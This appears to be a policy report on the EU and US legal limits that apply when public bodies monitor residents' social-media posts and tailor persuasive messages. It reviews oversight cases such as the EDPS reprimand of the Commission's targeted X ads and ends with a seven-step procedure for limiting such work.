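The AI Act bans some manipulative uses of artificial intelligence, but the conditions are demanding. As the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* sets out, a violation requires all of the following:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
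3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it also requires a link to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal of both bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Susser and colleagues have a similar concern, but a person can lose some autonomy without suffering the kind of harm needed for either ban to apply.

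These bans would probably allow a truthful vaccination message matched to a parent's values, even if the agency hid the matching. Disguised accounts run by an AI system are more likely to meet the first condition, but a regulator would still have to establish the others. The Act does not cover messages that people write and send without an AI system.

In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission advises authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, while EU institutions face a maximum of €1.5 million. The Commission also warns that a system permitted by the AI Act may still break data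 protection or discrimination law. Under *Recital 29*, common advertising practices should not be treated as manipulative in themselves, but only if they comply with other laws.

The latest additions to the Act don't change this. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, describes a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, the same day a grace period ended for older generative AI systems. Providers of those systems must now add a machine-readable mark to their output showing that it is AI-generated. Such a mark could help researchers find AI-written posts, but it wouldn't identify the agency that sent them.

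#### Political advertising

The EU's rules on political advertising are stricter about targeting. They have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. They cover messages from political actors, including local elected officials, and anyone else's messages if they are "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a legislative or regulatory process.

In the European Union, online political advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the people themselves and got their explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using political opinions, philosophical beliefs or other protected data. The law's recitals add that consent is required even if the data was public. Showing residents different political advertisements based on beliefs inferred from their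 posts would therefore be illegal.

Advertisers that target people lawfully must disclose the groups they targeted, the kinds of data they used and their reasons for choosing them. They must also explain any use of AI and publish the results of an annual risk assessment.

The exemptions are important for public agencies. They cover practical information about how to vote, and official information unless it is both liable and designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. A council can announce a proposal and explain its reasons without making a political advertisement, but the exemption doesn't cover a campaign designed to win support for a new zoning law.

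Some important uses of a moral index probably remain outside these rules:

- A health agency that encourages vaccination is trying to change a medical decision, not a vote or a law.
- A decision about one shelter may not count as a regulatory process, because the recitals describe this as making binding decisions "of general application". A message from the mayor could still count because the mayor is a political actor.
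- The limits on targeting apply online, so they don't cover paper letters, although the GDPR may.
- The labelling rules apply to advertising services that are normally paid for. Staff who post from disguised accounts without using personal data may avoid both the labelling and the targeting rules, though they could break platform rules and other laws.

### United States law

American federal law focuses more on what government agencies record and spend than on how they persuade. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech and religion. They may keep such records if a statute or the person concerned expressly allows it, or if the record is relevant to authorized law enforcement. A federal file listing named people's moral views on immigration would need to fit one of these exceptions.

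The Act doesn't restrict city councils in the same way, and it doesn't cover regional totals that describe no individual. State law may add limits. The First Amendment restricts how the government treats other people's speech, but it doesn't require the government to be neutral in its own speech. An agency can generally argue openly for its policies.

Congress also bars agencies from spending money on publicity or propaganda it hasn't authorized. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, treats messages that conceal the government's authorship as covert propaganda. That would cover many disguised accounts, but probably not an agency that signs every message and hides only why each group received a particular version. The Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive practices is aimed mainly at businesses, so it doesn't cover that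 case.

### How oversight bodies have responded

The closest documented case to tailoring by inferred values is the European Commission's 2023 advertising campaign on X for its proposed law against online child sexual abuse material. Critics called the law "chat control" because they feared it would lead to the scanning of private messages. PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X* reports that the campaign targeted Dutch-speaking users in the Netherlands and excluded people who had interacted with religious terms or with terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen" and "Alternative für Deutschland". X showed the advertisements more than 600,000 times.

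The privacy group noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It argued that the only reason to exclude "brexit" was to remove people who sympathized with Brexit, and that the Commission had neither their explicit consent nor any other legal basis. The Commission argued that it needed the campaign to exercise its right to propose laws, but the EDPS found that the Commission had not shown this.

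According to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*, the group filed the complaint in November 2023 and the EDPS reprimanded the Commission on 13 December 2024. By then the campaign was long over. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) includes a comment that the EDPS could have imposed a ban, but that the rules for EU institutions made a fine unlikely. The Commission said it would assess the decision.

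The EDPS also held the Commission responsible for the targeting, even though it took place on X. An agency that uses a platform's advertising tools keeps some responsibility for the targeting. The case was about who saw the advertisements and did not address whether moral wording was manipulative.

Other oversight bodies have examined the monitoring itself. The Dutch army set up a centre in March 2020 to analyse information about the pandemic, including from social media. The defence minister stopped its data collection that November, after the newspaper *NRC* reported on it. An independent commission later concluded that the centre had no legal basis. Officials had a plausible purpose in an emergency, but they had not established whether the army was allowed to do the work.

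The US Postal Service's inspector general reviewed a programme in which postal inspectors searched social media, including for posts about protests. The inspector general concluded in 2022 that some keyword searches had exceeded the inspectors' legal authority because the terms had no connection with the mail. The Postal Inspection Service disputed this. A council could make the same mistake by collecting posts about a shelter and then keeping the search running to see who criticizes the mayor.

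In 2015, the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had used covert propaganda to support its clean-water rule. The agency had written a message backing the rule and used a service called Thunderclap to post it at the same moment from the accounts of people who had signed up. Those people knew where the message came from, but their followers could not tell that the agency had written it. Because the GAO objected even though the accounts belonged to real people who had agreed to take part, a network of invented residents would be harder still to defend.

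In all four cases, the oversight body gave its verdict after the work had begun, and usually after it had ended. An agency that wants to avoid harm has to set some limits for itself in advance.

### A decision procedure for a public body

A public body could take the following steps in order and stop at the first one it can't satisfy. They go beyond what the law requires in several places, and the body would still need legal advice about its own powers.

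1. State the purpose. Before collecting any posts, name the decision that the index will inform and the uses it must not have. "Find out which questions residents have about the shelter" is specific enough to check. "Understand public sentiment" would permit almost anything. Winning a vote, identifying critics and deciding who receives a service should be on the list of forbidden uses.

2. Show that the index and any tailoring are necessary. Compare the index with a small survey, an open-ended question and a visit to the district. Then make a separate case for tailoring, by testing whether matched messages do better than the best general one. If they don't, publish the general message.

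3. Keep only group-level results. Give no one an individual moral profile, don't match posts with council records, and don't publish results for groups so small that neighbours could identify the people in them. Counting each person once requires some way to recognize an account, so replace usernames with codes, restrict access to them and delete them when the count is finished. If the body wants to follow the same people over time or link their posts to a survey, it should ask for their consent.

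4. Publish every message. Put all versions on one public page when the first is sent, with the sender, the intended audience and the reason for the wording. Check them against one list of facts and commitments. Each recipient should be able to find the other versions from the message itself, and no message should come from a disguised account.

5. Report errors with the results. Give the classifier's false positive and false negative rates, the margin of error, the latest comparison with a survey, and an estimate of which residents are missing. If the body has no survey, it should describe the index as a record of posts and not as public opinion. It should also give the dates of its own campaigns, so that readers can see when its messages may have affected the index.

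6. Arrange outside review. Someone who doesn't report to the officials running the campaign should examine the plan before it begins and the results at fixed intervals. The reviewer needs access to the unpublished tests as well as the final messages, and the power to suspend the work. Residents who rarely post should have a place in the review, because they are the least able to correct the index by using it.

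7. Set the grounds for stopping in advance. The body should stop if it finds that staff have used the data for a forbidden purpose, disguised a sender or made incompatible promises. It should also stop using the index as evidence of attitudes if a survey contradicts it by more than the stated errors can explain, or if it does no better than the last survey alone. When the original decision has been made, collection should end and the body should delete the posts it no longer has a lawful reason to keep. A new purpose would require starting again at the first step.
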